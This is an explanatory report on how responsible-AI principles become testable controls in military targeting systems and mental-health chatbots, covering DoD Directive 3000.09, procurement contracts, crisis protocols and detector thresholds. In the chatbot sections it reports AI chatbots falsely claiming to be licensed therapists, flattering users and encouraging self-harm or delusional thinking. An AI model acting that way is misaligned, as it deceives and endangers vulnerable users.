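# Responsible AI principles and operational controls in military and mental-health systems

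## What responsible AI principles say and what counts as a control

Responsible AI principles are short public commitments about how an organisation will build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, armed forces, health bodies, professional associations and companies have written them. A typical set has five or six entries and promises that systems will be transparent and fair, that people will answer for them, and that humans will keep some form of control. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026), a review of research on AI governance in organisations, cites a count of more than 160 such sets. It also cites earlier work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who found the field converging on five ideas: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and know who answers for it).

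A principle is a general statement of how people should build or use AI, such as "humans stay accountable", with no test of compliance. An operational control is a specific technical or organisational measure that changes what a deployed system or its users can do, and an inspector can check that it is in place. Examples include a software lock that holds back a strike request until a named officer has signed it, and code that interrupts a chatbot conversation when the user mentions suicide. Jafari and colleagues use the phrase "principles-to-practices gap" for the distance between abstract commitments and the concrete guidance that organisations need. Some critics think most principles never become concrete guidance.

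### Who builds, buys, uses and suffers from these systems

Defence agencies' own teams and commercial firms develop military AI. NATO recognised in its 2021 AI strategy that private companies and universities lead the field. Defence ministries and the armed services buy these systems, and analysts, operators and commanders use them. The US Defense Department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Maven, a project the department began in 2017, picks out and labels objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. On that description it is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or summarises but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select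 and engage targets without further human action. Suppliers may attach a usage policy, which sets contractual limits on what customers may do with a model, but the department called in its January 2026 strategy for models free of any such limits that could restrict lawful military uses. Errors harm people in or near the place struck, including civilians and sometimes the force's own members.

People use two kinds of product for mental-health support: mental-health chatbots, which companies offer for emotional support or therapy, and general assistants, such as ChatGPT, which are made for all purposes. Some psychologists and clinics choose tools for their practice, but often a person opens an app without any institution buying it. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November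 2026. At that date the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised no chatbot for mental health care. The person harmed by these products is usually the user. The American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body for US psychologists, warns in its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) that chatbots have encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and delusional thinking in vulnerable users, including children.

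Military and mental-health systems are comparable in three ways, although a defence ministry and a consumer app company have little in common as institutions, and people under an air strike, unlike app users, have not agreed to any terms of service. First, a wrong output can lead to a death in either setting. Second, the people harmed by an error can seldom contest it, since a person misidentified from the air has no way of knowing that software proposed them, and a person in crisis is badly placed to argue with a reply. Third, outsiders have little information about either kind of system. Military records are secret, while companies hold the chat logs and, as APA points out, mostly do not publish their models' training data, which rules out systematic evaluation from outside.

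### The texts

The Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, after 15 months of work by an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board. They cover combat and non-combat uses alike. In the wording of the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, slightly condensed, they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
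- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are transparent and auditable.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across its whole life cycle.
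- Governable: the department designs systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they behave in unintended ways.

The board's draft differed from the adopted text in a few words. In the draft, as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019) reported it, human beings were to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use. The adopted text omits "outcomes", so an official can accept responsibility for using a system properly and still disclaim responsibility for the results. The adopted text also weakens "avoid" to "minimize" in the principle on bias, but it covers unintended bias of any kind, while the draft covered only bias that would inadvertently harm people.

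NATO agreed six principles in 2021. Five closely resemble the American ones: responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The sixth, lawfulness, commits members to national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply. NATO also adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" to governability. In October 2022 it set up a review board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). When it later revised its AI strategy, NATO kept all six principles and promised standards, assessment templates and shared testing.

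The main international text on AI in health is the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, reissued as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Its six principles cover human autonomy, people's well-being and safety (together with the wider public good), transparency (including whether people can understand and explain a system), accountability, equity between groups, and AI that is responsive and sustainable. Protecting autonomy means that humans stay in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, and that patients give valid informed consent. Under accountability, the guidance introduces a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate the technology and institutions set points of human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. According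 to a note in the ITU edition, the document is informative and mandatory provisions are outside its scope. WHO has since issued guidance on regulation and on large multi-modal models, and BioDiritto, an Italian biolaw site, finds a common set of principles across the series.

APA's 2025 ethical guidance is for practising psychologists. According to a summary by Videra Health, a company that sells patient-engagement software, APA asks them to tell patients when and how AI is used in their care, check AI output for accuracy, favour tools tested across diverse groups, and keep overseeing anything the AI produces. In its health advisory for the public, developers and lawmakers, APA tells developers to disclose clearly and persistently that the user is talking to an AI, and to build in safeguards that detect and interrupt harmful conversations.

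All these bodies endorse transparency, accountability, fairness and human oversight. They agree most on fairness. The two military texts commit to minimising unintended bias, WHO wants monitoring for disproportionate effects on particular groups, and APA warns that models trained mostly on English-language, Western material have limited ability to support anyone else. They agree less on transparency. The Defense Department promises that "relevant personnel" will understand its AI. WHO extends this to patients, users and regulators, and wants enough information published before deployment for the public to debate whether and how to use a system. APA wants consumers, at a minimum, to know that they are dealing with a machine. The military texts hold people accountable for AI but give the people it harms no way to complain, whereas WHO calls for ways to question an algorithm's decision and obtain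 redress.

The principles are worded most loosely on human oversight. They call for "appropriate" judgment, "appropriate" interaction and "appropriately" understandable systems, so someone else must decide what is appropriate for a given machine in a given situation.

### From principle to evidence

That decision takes four steps. An organisation starts from a principle, then writes a requirement for a particular system in a particular use, specific enough that somebody could fail to meet it. Next, it installs an operational control that makes people or software meet the requirement. Last, it gathers evidence that the control is present and has the intended effect.

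APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026), a guide for psychologists who are considering an AI tool, turns the principle of informed consent into a yes-or-no question about whether the tool provides guidance on obtaining consent or a sample form, "and/or" requires the provider to attest to having obtained consent before using it. Guidance and a sample form do not change what a psychologist can do, but a required attestation does if the tool will not open without it. A "yes" on the checklist may therefore refer to a control or only to a document, and even the attestation does not show that the patient understood.

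*Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, argues that each NATO principle needs its own interpretation in each military context. It divides military activity into five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war, which gives 75 contexts. For an underwater vehicle that must avoid a mine, transparency means showing the operator, in real time, the system's confidence in a noisy sonar reading. For a satellite that has hours or days to avoid a collision, it can mean a detailed audit before and after the manoeuvre.

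Oversight varies as much. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. Meerveld and Lindelauf hold that high-intensity combat demands full human control over weapons, but that software agents defending a network often act where nobody can oversee every step, so accountability depends instead on how the agent is designed and whether its behaviour can be traced. The usual answer in such cases is bounded autonomy, in which a system acts alone only within limits that people set beforehand on place, time, task or type of action. Outside those limits, it stops or asks a person. For instance, an agent guarding a power grid might be free to isolate an infected computer but have to ask before doing anything that could cut off civilian customers.

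Evidence depends on auditability, the property that an authorised outsider can reconstruct and verify what a system did, on what inputs, and with whose approval. The Defense Department's "traceable" principle covers less. It applies the word "auditable" to methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, all of which concern how engineers made the system. A department could make all of these auditable and still be unable to show why a particular object appeared on a target list.

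### Human oversight of software that proposes targets

Suppose a headquarters uses a decision-support system that scans drone video and proposes targets. The Defense Department's principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This principle can fail simply because it is vague. An officer who studies each proposal for ten minutes and one who approves fifty at a glance can both claim to have followed it.

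The headquarters might require a trained officer to confirm each proposed target against at least one source that the software did not use before the target goes forward. This gives the officer a specific duty that they can fail to carry out. But the rule may work for planned strikes and fail when a missile launcher is in view for only four minutes. It may also check the wrong thing, because an officer could satisfy it by correctly confirming that the object is a launcher without ever looking at the apartment block beside it.

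As a control to keep a human in the loop, the software could refuse to forward any target until the officer has opened the second source and entered a name and a reason. It could also cap how many proposals reach one officer in an hour. The most likely failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The officer could meet every requirement by opening the second image, seeing what the label led them to expect, and signing, without making an independent judgement. A commander under pressure might also lift the cap.

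The log of signatures proves only that people signed. A better test is to mix known false targets in with the real proposals and count how many the officers reject. Even good evidence can fail to reach anyone who could act on it. If the unit deletes the video, or if classification rules keep the log from every outside inspector, no one outside the headquarters can check its work.

### Human oversight of a support chatbot

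The same principle of human control is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a targeting cell, which already has officers in the room. A chat has no human overseer unless some control brings one in. ITU's text has humans remaining in control of medical decisions, and APA's guidance for psychologists makes the clinician the overseer, so both assume a clinician is present. Someone confiding in a general assistant has none, and the company can say that its product makes no medical decisions. APA identifies this mismatch between the stated purpose of products and how people use them as a central gap in regulation.

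A requirement might be that when a user shows signs of suicide risk, the system stops ordinary conversation and connects the user to a trained person within a set number of minutes. Nobody has settled the details. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports that at a January 2026 workshop of more than 30 experts, Caroline Figueroa of Delft University of Technology pointed to an urgent need for consensus on crisis referral and accountability. Until there is consensus, a company can choose its own threshold and adopt a requirement so weak that displaying a telephone number meets it.

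The matching control is a crisis protocol, the fixed steps a chatbot takes when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm risk. In one possible design, a second program scores every message, and above a certain score it replaces the chatbot's reply with a fixed text and alerts a counsellor. The counsellor is on the loop, since no one could approve every reply in every conversation. The scoring program may miss a user who hints instead of stating a plan, and the chatbot then replies as usual. GAO notes that chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their point of view, and that there is no universal way to turn this off. Even when the protocol triggers correctly, the alert can go to a line that no one is staffing.

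To test the protocol, a company could run scripted conversations with simulated users at risk, count how often the protocol starts, and then check real logs to see how many people reached a counsellor. Scripts in which users state their intent bluntly will make the protocol look more reliable than it is. The results also go out of date quickly, because the company can change the underlying model the week after the test. Real logs would be more convincing, but they contain some of the most intimate things people write. Privacy is therefore a legitimate reason to keep auditors out, though it also helps the company avoid scrutiny.

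## The case for turning principles into military requirements

Many of the officials and engineers who work on military AI would concede that "appropriate levels of judgment" does not, on its own, specify what a system or its operators must do. They see a principle as the starting point for a specification. It begins to affect practice when engineers can test a design against it, a contract requires the supplier to meet it, and commanders train their people and give orders accordingly. Aircraft safety developed in a similar way, from a general wish for safe aeroplanes to test standards, maintenance logs and rules about who may sign an aircraft off.

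People who hold this view also argue that careful testing need not slow adoption. Soldiers tend not to rely on equipment they distrust, so a system that has passed realistic tests should spread faster than one backed only by a promise. The Department of Defense made a similar argument when it reissued its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said the new version would help the United States remain the world leader in developing and deploying new systems. The policy had grown from 15 pages to 24, but advocates told Breaking Defense that it would help weapon developers, who could now follow a flowchart and take questions to a central working group. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gave a strategic reason for care in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wrote that the United States could lose access to allied bases and airspace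 after one friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, and that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause one.

The link between trust and speed is plausible, though armed forces also adopt weapons quickly for other reasons. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) attribute Ukraine's rapid purchases of AI-enabled drones to an existential need to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. An army in that position will use whatever works soonest, so the argument from trust better fits a force that can do without a system it doubts.

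### The American chain from principle to test

In May 2021 Hicks signed a memorandum that reaffirmed the five principles of 2020 and set out six tenets for applying them: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a Responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. Requirements validation means writing the principles into the performance requirements that senior officers approve for a new capability. Warfighter trust covers training and testing, including testing that shows operators an algorithm's confidence level for its output. The ecosystem is the department's work with allies, companies and universities.

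The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022, dividing the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigning them to particular offices. In November 2023 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office released the Responsible AI toolkit, a voluntary online process for project teams. A team identifies which principles its project puts at risk, writes down how the system could go wrong, picks tools and measures for those risks, and keeps a record from design through use.

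Test and evaluation is the last step, and it is compulsory for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behaviour that nobody planned. After the first round of operational tests, the programme must collect data from the system and retest it after changes to make sure that an update has not degraded a safety feature.

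"Traceable" shows how this chain can turn a principle into a military requirement. In 2020 the principle promised that relevant personnel would understand the technology. The tenets and the Pathway assigned that work to the people who write requirements and run acquisitions, and the toolkit gave project teams a log to fill in. The directive made it a design rule: the Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A neighbouring rule requires the operator's display to give clear feedback on the system's status, which could include, for instance, which actions the machine will perform and which the operator must. A tester can check this by putting twenty trained operators in front of the display, asking each what the weapon is about to do, and counting the wrong answers.

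Some of the original vagueness remains, however. The term "relevant personnel" appears at every stage without a definition, and the directive does not specify a record of why a weapon struck one object and not another. The directive also instructs two offices to work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, so the department was still assigning that job almost three years after adopting the principles.

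### What fairness means for target recognition

"Equitable" is harder to turn into a requirement. A sensible reading is that a recognition model's mistakes should not fall much more heavily on some civilians than on others. It cannot mean treating everything in view alike, because the model has to treat a missile launcher and a lorry differently.

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly flags 200 of them as launchers. Its false-alarm rate is 2%, so it meets a requirement that caps the overall rate at 2%. But the model flags 90 of the 9,000 cars and vans, or 1%, and 110 of the 1,000 water tankers, or 11%. The overall rate doesn't show that a tanker driver is eleven times as likely as a car or van driver to end up on a list of proposed targets.

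A stricter requirement would set a ceiling for every class of civilian object that testers can name:

P(flagged | civilian object of class *g*) ≤ 2%, for each class *g*

A ceiling works better than a demand for equal rates, because a developer could equalise the rates by making the model worse at recognising cars. But the ceiling protects only the classes for which testers have images. If nobody photographed the local water tankers, the test will miss any errors the model makes on them.

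The 2% ceiling on false alarms also doesn't account for how rare real targets are. Suppose the model meets that limit in every class and ten real launchers are hidden among the 10,000 civilian vehicles. If it finds all ten, it produces 210 flags, about 95% of them wrong. In a second area with as many civilian vehicles but a hundred launchers, it would produce 300 flags if it found every launcher, and two-thirds would be wrong. An officer who learned to trust its flags in the second area would be badly misled in the first, even though the software and its false-alarm rate are the same. A fairness requirement for target recognition therefore needs to specify at least the false-alarm rate for each class and the share of flags that are correct in the area where the force will use the model.

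Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is less specific. It requires reviewers to verify that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets", and that there are plans to keep its AI consistent with the ethical principles. The review covers bias only through that general reference to the principles.

### Directive 3000.09 and the review of autonomous weapons

The 2012 directive defines weapon categories by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does too, but a person can step in and stop an engagement, which puts the operator on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The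 Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, so "any tank of this model" does not qualify.

All these weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, this standard calls for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control of it. A human therefore does not have to approve each shot, though people often assume the standard requires this. For example, an officer can meet the standard by deciding to release a weapon over a stretch of sea where only warships are present, and then letting it choose among them. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023)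 accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The strongest control in the directive is a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must pass twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The standard of proof is higher at the second review. At the first, the reviewers look for a suitable design, plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they require a demonstration that the weapon, its interface and its operators' training allow appropriate judgment. The programme must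 also have a way to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the use of the weapon, and must have shown that it can quickly reprogram theweapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or saturating attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
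- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

An autonomous weapon meant to attack people therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need. The directive excludes several kinds of system, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most here because it leaves out decision-support systems that propose targets to a person.

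The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them, even if the hardware can do more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the machines could carry out the whole attack themselves. One example is the Altius drone, which the American defence company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. When only procedure limits a weapon, a commander could make it autonomous without changing the hardware. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, but a software lock would be a stronger safeguard than that rule.

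Outsiders can learn little about how the review works in practice. According to Lawfare, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Four years later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required the Defense Department to report to lawmakers every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify them of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

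### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. The department may have changed the policy without publishing it, since the law requires it only to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days. Gallego had objected in his letter that 90 days might not allow enough analysis of the risks to American troops.

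The order reopened an argument about the definitions. Just Security proposes keeping but tightening them, and describes a case in which they fail. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one. The commander chose a specific target group, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. But if a drone can recognise only a model of tank, it cannot tell which tanks belonged to the formation. It is then in effect attacking a type of target, which the directive does not accept as a specific target group, so the enemy's scattering has changed the weapon's category in flight.

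*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls for a larger change. It argues that the directive's test concerns a function, selecting and engaging targets, but officials still apply it to objects such as drones and missiles. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets to many drones, and determine what to strike and when. CSIS would treat any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, including the software that commands the munitions.

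This would close a gap, but a narrower one than it seems, because a targeting program that waits for a person to approve each strike would still fall outside the CSIS definition, even if the approval is rushed. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill goes further and would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The policy could then cover software that generates target lists or plans, even when a person makes the decision.

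The directive's definition of failure supports the House committee's approach. The Department of Defense wants to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose a program wrongly labels a farmer as a fighter, an officer accepts the label, and a missile kills him. Under a literal reading of the definition, the engagement was intended, and the missile performed as designed. The error happened in software that the directive does not cover.

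### Procurement as the point where suppliers are bound

A directive binds the department's own staff but not its suppliers, who are bound by contract. Goussac and Boulanin therefore see procurement as the best place to turn commitments into obligations. They divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers, selecting one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. Specifying requirements and managing the contract matter most for AI principles. Before inviting bids, the military can write explicit, testable requirements that are suitable for a contract, which is cheaper than adding them later. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures.

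A contract can give "traceable" the commercial detail that the directive lacks. It could require the supplier to provide a description of the training data, record every version of the model, log each output with the input that produced it, and let the buyer's engineers inspect the logs. The buyer could withhold payment if any of these were missing. For "equitable", the contract could include the ceiling on false alarms for each class of vehicle. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish such expectations, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, so that companies can design for them from the start. They also expect this to make procurement more efficient, because suppliers and officials would spend less time on repeated requests for documents.

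AI fits badly into the way armed forces usually buy equipment. The US Air Force began planning the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received its first aircraft in 2011, whereas representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Traditional buying also assumes a finished product that testers can certify once. When a supplier sells AI as a service and keeps updating it, the model in use may no longer be the one that was certified. Contracts can bar updates that the buyer has not approved, and NSPM-11 calls for such terms.

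Testing is a harder problem because engineers struggle to apply formal methods of proving reliability to machine learning. Buyers depend instead on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system might fail. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want armed forces to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. Without it, they would have to rely on the seller's own measurements to judge whether a system meets the error rate in its contract. Goussac and Boulanin also acknowledge that it is hard to establish how states that have sped up their buying are applying their commitments to responsible AI. There is little public evidence so far of what contracts have achieved, so the case for procurement rests on their potential.

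Britain and, since March 2026, Australia have their own policies for AI in defence. The British rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication on "dependable" AI from November 2024. They require defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for whether their organisation's AI work follows the ministry's ethical principles. The American directive refers a narrow class of weapons to three of the department's most senior officials. The British rules put a named person closer to the work and cover AI of every kind, so a program that proposes targets has a responsible officer even though it is not a weapon. But that officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may find it harder to refuse than an outside reviewer would.

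### Requirements that depend on context

The main doubt about this approach is that no requirement suits every situation. Meerveld and Lindelauf's 75 military contexts suggest this, as does the target-recognition example, where a false-alarm rate that is tolerable in one district can overwhelm an officer with errors in the next. A requirement loose enough to apply everywhere is closer to a principle, while a strict one may forbid something sensible, such as letting a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles when no human could react in time.

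American officials have replied that the looseness of "appropriate" is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a "flexible term" because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, domains of warfare, operational contexts and even functions within one weapon. That reasoning could justify any level of human judgment unless someone decides the right level for a given weapon and writes it down.

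The senior review is supposed to apply a fixed general principle through requirements that change with the use. Its approval covers a particular weapon with particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If any of these changes so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the reviewers approved, the Department of Defense requires a new review before development and another before fielding. The toolkit applies the same idea to other software by having each team select the assessments that suit its project.

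Tailoring can also lower the standard, and the people best placed to tailor a requirement are often those who want the system soonest. A programme office that moves a weapon from desert to farmland must first recognise that the environment differs "substantially". The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but it does so at the request of a military service or defence agency. Legislation may not settle the matter either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

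## The case for turning principles into clinical safeguards

Psychotherapists make mistakes, and their profession has routines for limiting the harm. A therapist takes a history before starting treatment, refers people whose problems are outside the therapist's training, asks directly about suicide, agrees on a safety plan and takes hard cases to a supervisor. Many clinicians and developers think mental-health AI can be made responsible by copying these routines. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, proposed clinician credentialing as a model for overseeing chatbots, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Her proposal includes standards for development teams, reviews of transcripts or simulated sessions, and continuing surveillance.

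On this view, a developer can model "human oversight" on how clinics already supervise trainees who see patients alone, and the software does not have to be perfect. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, compared such tools at the same meeting to self-driving cars, where the benchmark is human performance. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) reports that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and that they often do not get consistent treatment.

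Eight controls carry most of this approach:

| Control | Principle it serves | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope, with refusals outside it | Reliability, safety | Whether the product turns away the users and requests it excludes |
| Disclosure that the user is talking to a machine | Transparency, informed consent | When the notice appears, and whether the chatbot ever contradicts it |
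| Risk detection | Safety | How many at-risk test users it catches, and how many others it flags |
| Crisis protocol and hand-over to a person | Human oversight, safety | How long a user waits for a trained person |
| Session limits | Well-being | Whether the session actually stops |
| Clinician supervision | Human oversight, accountability | How many patients each clinician covers |
| Testing across groups and diagnoses | Fairness | The error rate for each group |
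| Incident reporting | Accountability | Who receives reports, and how soon |

### What a product promises

How much each control matters depends on the product's purpose. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) examines what responsibility requires of tools that people use without a clinician. The researchers, who build such tools themselves, interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, read more than 100 US policy documents, and then took their tentative findings to some of the same experts and to new ones. They chose not to interview patients or users.

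In the first interviews, participants agreed on little except that some tools resemble nutritional supplements and others resemble over-the-counter drugs. The researchers extended this analogy to four types of tool. A drug-like tool guarantees relief for a specific condition, as a chatbot validated in clinical trials might. A tool like a primary care provider guarantees that it will either deliver a treatment effectively or refer the user to someone who can. A supplement-like tool contains a proven treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, which works on patterns of thought and behaviour), but doesn't guarantee that it will help. A tool like a yoga instructor, such as a journaling app, guides the user through an exercise, also without guaranteeing that it will help.

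For the first two types, the experts prioritized safety, effectiveness and equal access. For the other two, they worried less about whether the tool works and more about whether it displaces clinical care or friendships. They also wanted every tool to have an "active ingredient", a proven mechanism by which it helps. No one has specified such a mechanism for ChatGPT when people use it to unwind, and no expert gave a tool of that kind as an example of responsible design.

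The experts disagreed about how much harm a benefit can justify. A psychiatric nurse practitioner pointed to lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Most experts from medicine and health policy accepted similar reasoning for chatbots, while most from ethics and design did not. The comparison omits the prescriber, who warns the patient and can stop the drug, whereas a person who downloads an app may have nobody in that role.

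Cooper and colleagues would test how well a tool detects suicidal thoughts and connects the user with care. The test would apply to any tool that people could use for mental-health support, including general assistants, whatever its makers promise.

### Scope, disclosure and session limits

Unpacked, a service from the company Limbic, shows how narrow a scope can be. A voice agent delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone to people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article from the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, reports that Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and patients over 80 with signs of frailty.

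Screening at enrolment alone cannot enforce this scope, because a depressed patient can become suicidal in the third week. Unpacked therefore checks each message before it reaches the language model and sends an at-risk patient to a human instead. A second set of checks examines the model's draft reply before the patient hears it. Enforcing scope is harder for a general assistant, since the same user may ask for a recipe and then describe a suicide plan. Cooper and colleagues leave open how one tool should move between those roles.

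A disclosure notice on the first screen does little if the chatbot later claims to be a licensed therapist, which two researchers told the FDA meeting many chatbots do. A stronger control would also block such claims in the output. But Tom Maddox, who took part in the committee's discussion, argued that reminders cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what non-human systems are allowed to do. An expert in the interview study compared warnings on ChatGPT to the nutrition label on a packet of biscuits, which people read before eating the biscuits anyway.

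Session limits address overuse and dependence, and they also matter because safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes "gentle reminders" to take breaks. Unlike a limit, which ends the session, a reminder lets the user continue. A limit needs an exception for emergencies, or it could cut off someone in crisis. Limits also reduce engagement, which gives a company that depends on frequent use a reason to prefer reminders.

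### Risk detection, from classifier to response

A risk detector starts with a classifier, the program that scores messages for a crisis protocol. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled using written definitions, which must cover hard cases such as whether "I just want it all to stop" counts. The classifier also needs to take earlier messages into account, because scoring each message separately would miss patterns that develop over several interactions. A clinical social worker in the interview study recommended looking for extreme behaviour, very positive or very negative, across three to five consecutive interactions, even when they are spread over 24 hours.

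The developer then sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

As with launchers hidden among civilian vehicles, the share of alarms that are true also depends on how rare the risk is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, that is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (illustrative figures, not measurements of any product):

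- True alarms: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- Missed users: 1,500 − 1,350 = 150
- False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of alarms that are true: 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

So about seven out of eight alarms are false. The table compares this threshold with a lower and a higher one, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
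|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 300 more people and adds about 30 false alarms for each of them. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 105 and adds about 380 false alarms for each. If trained reviewers spent ten minutes on every alarm and 30 hours a week on this work, the company would need about 11 of them at the high threshold, 63 at the middle and 285 at the low. ChatGPT is far larger than this example. Cooper and colleagues put the number of people who talk to it about suicide at over a million a week. At the same prevalence and the middle threshold, there would be about 7.6 million alarms a week, which would require about 42,000 reviewers.

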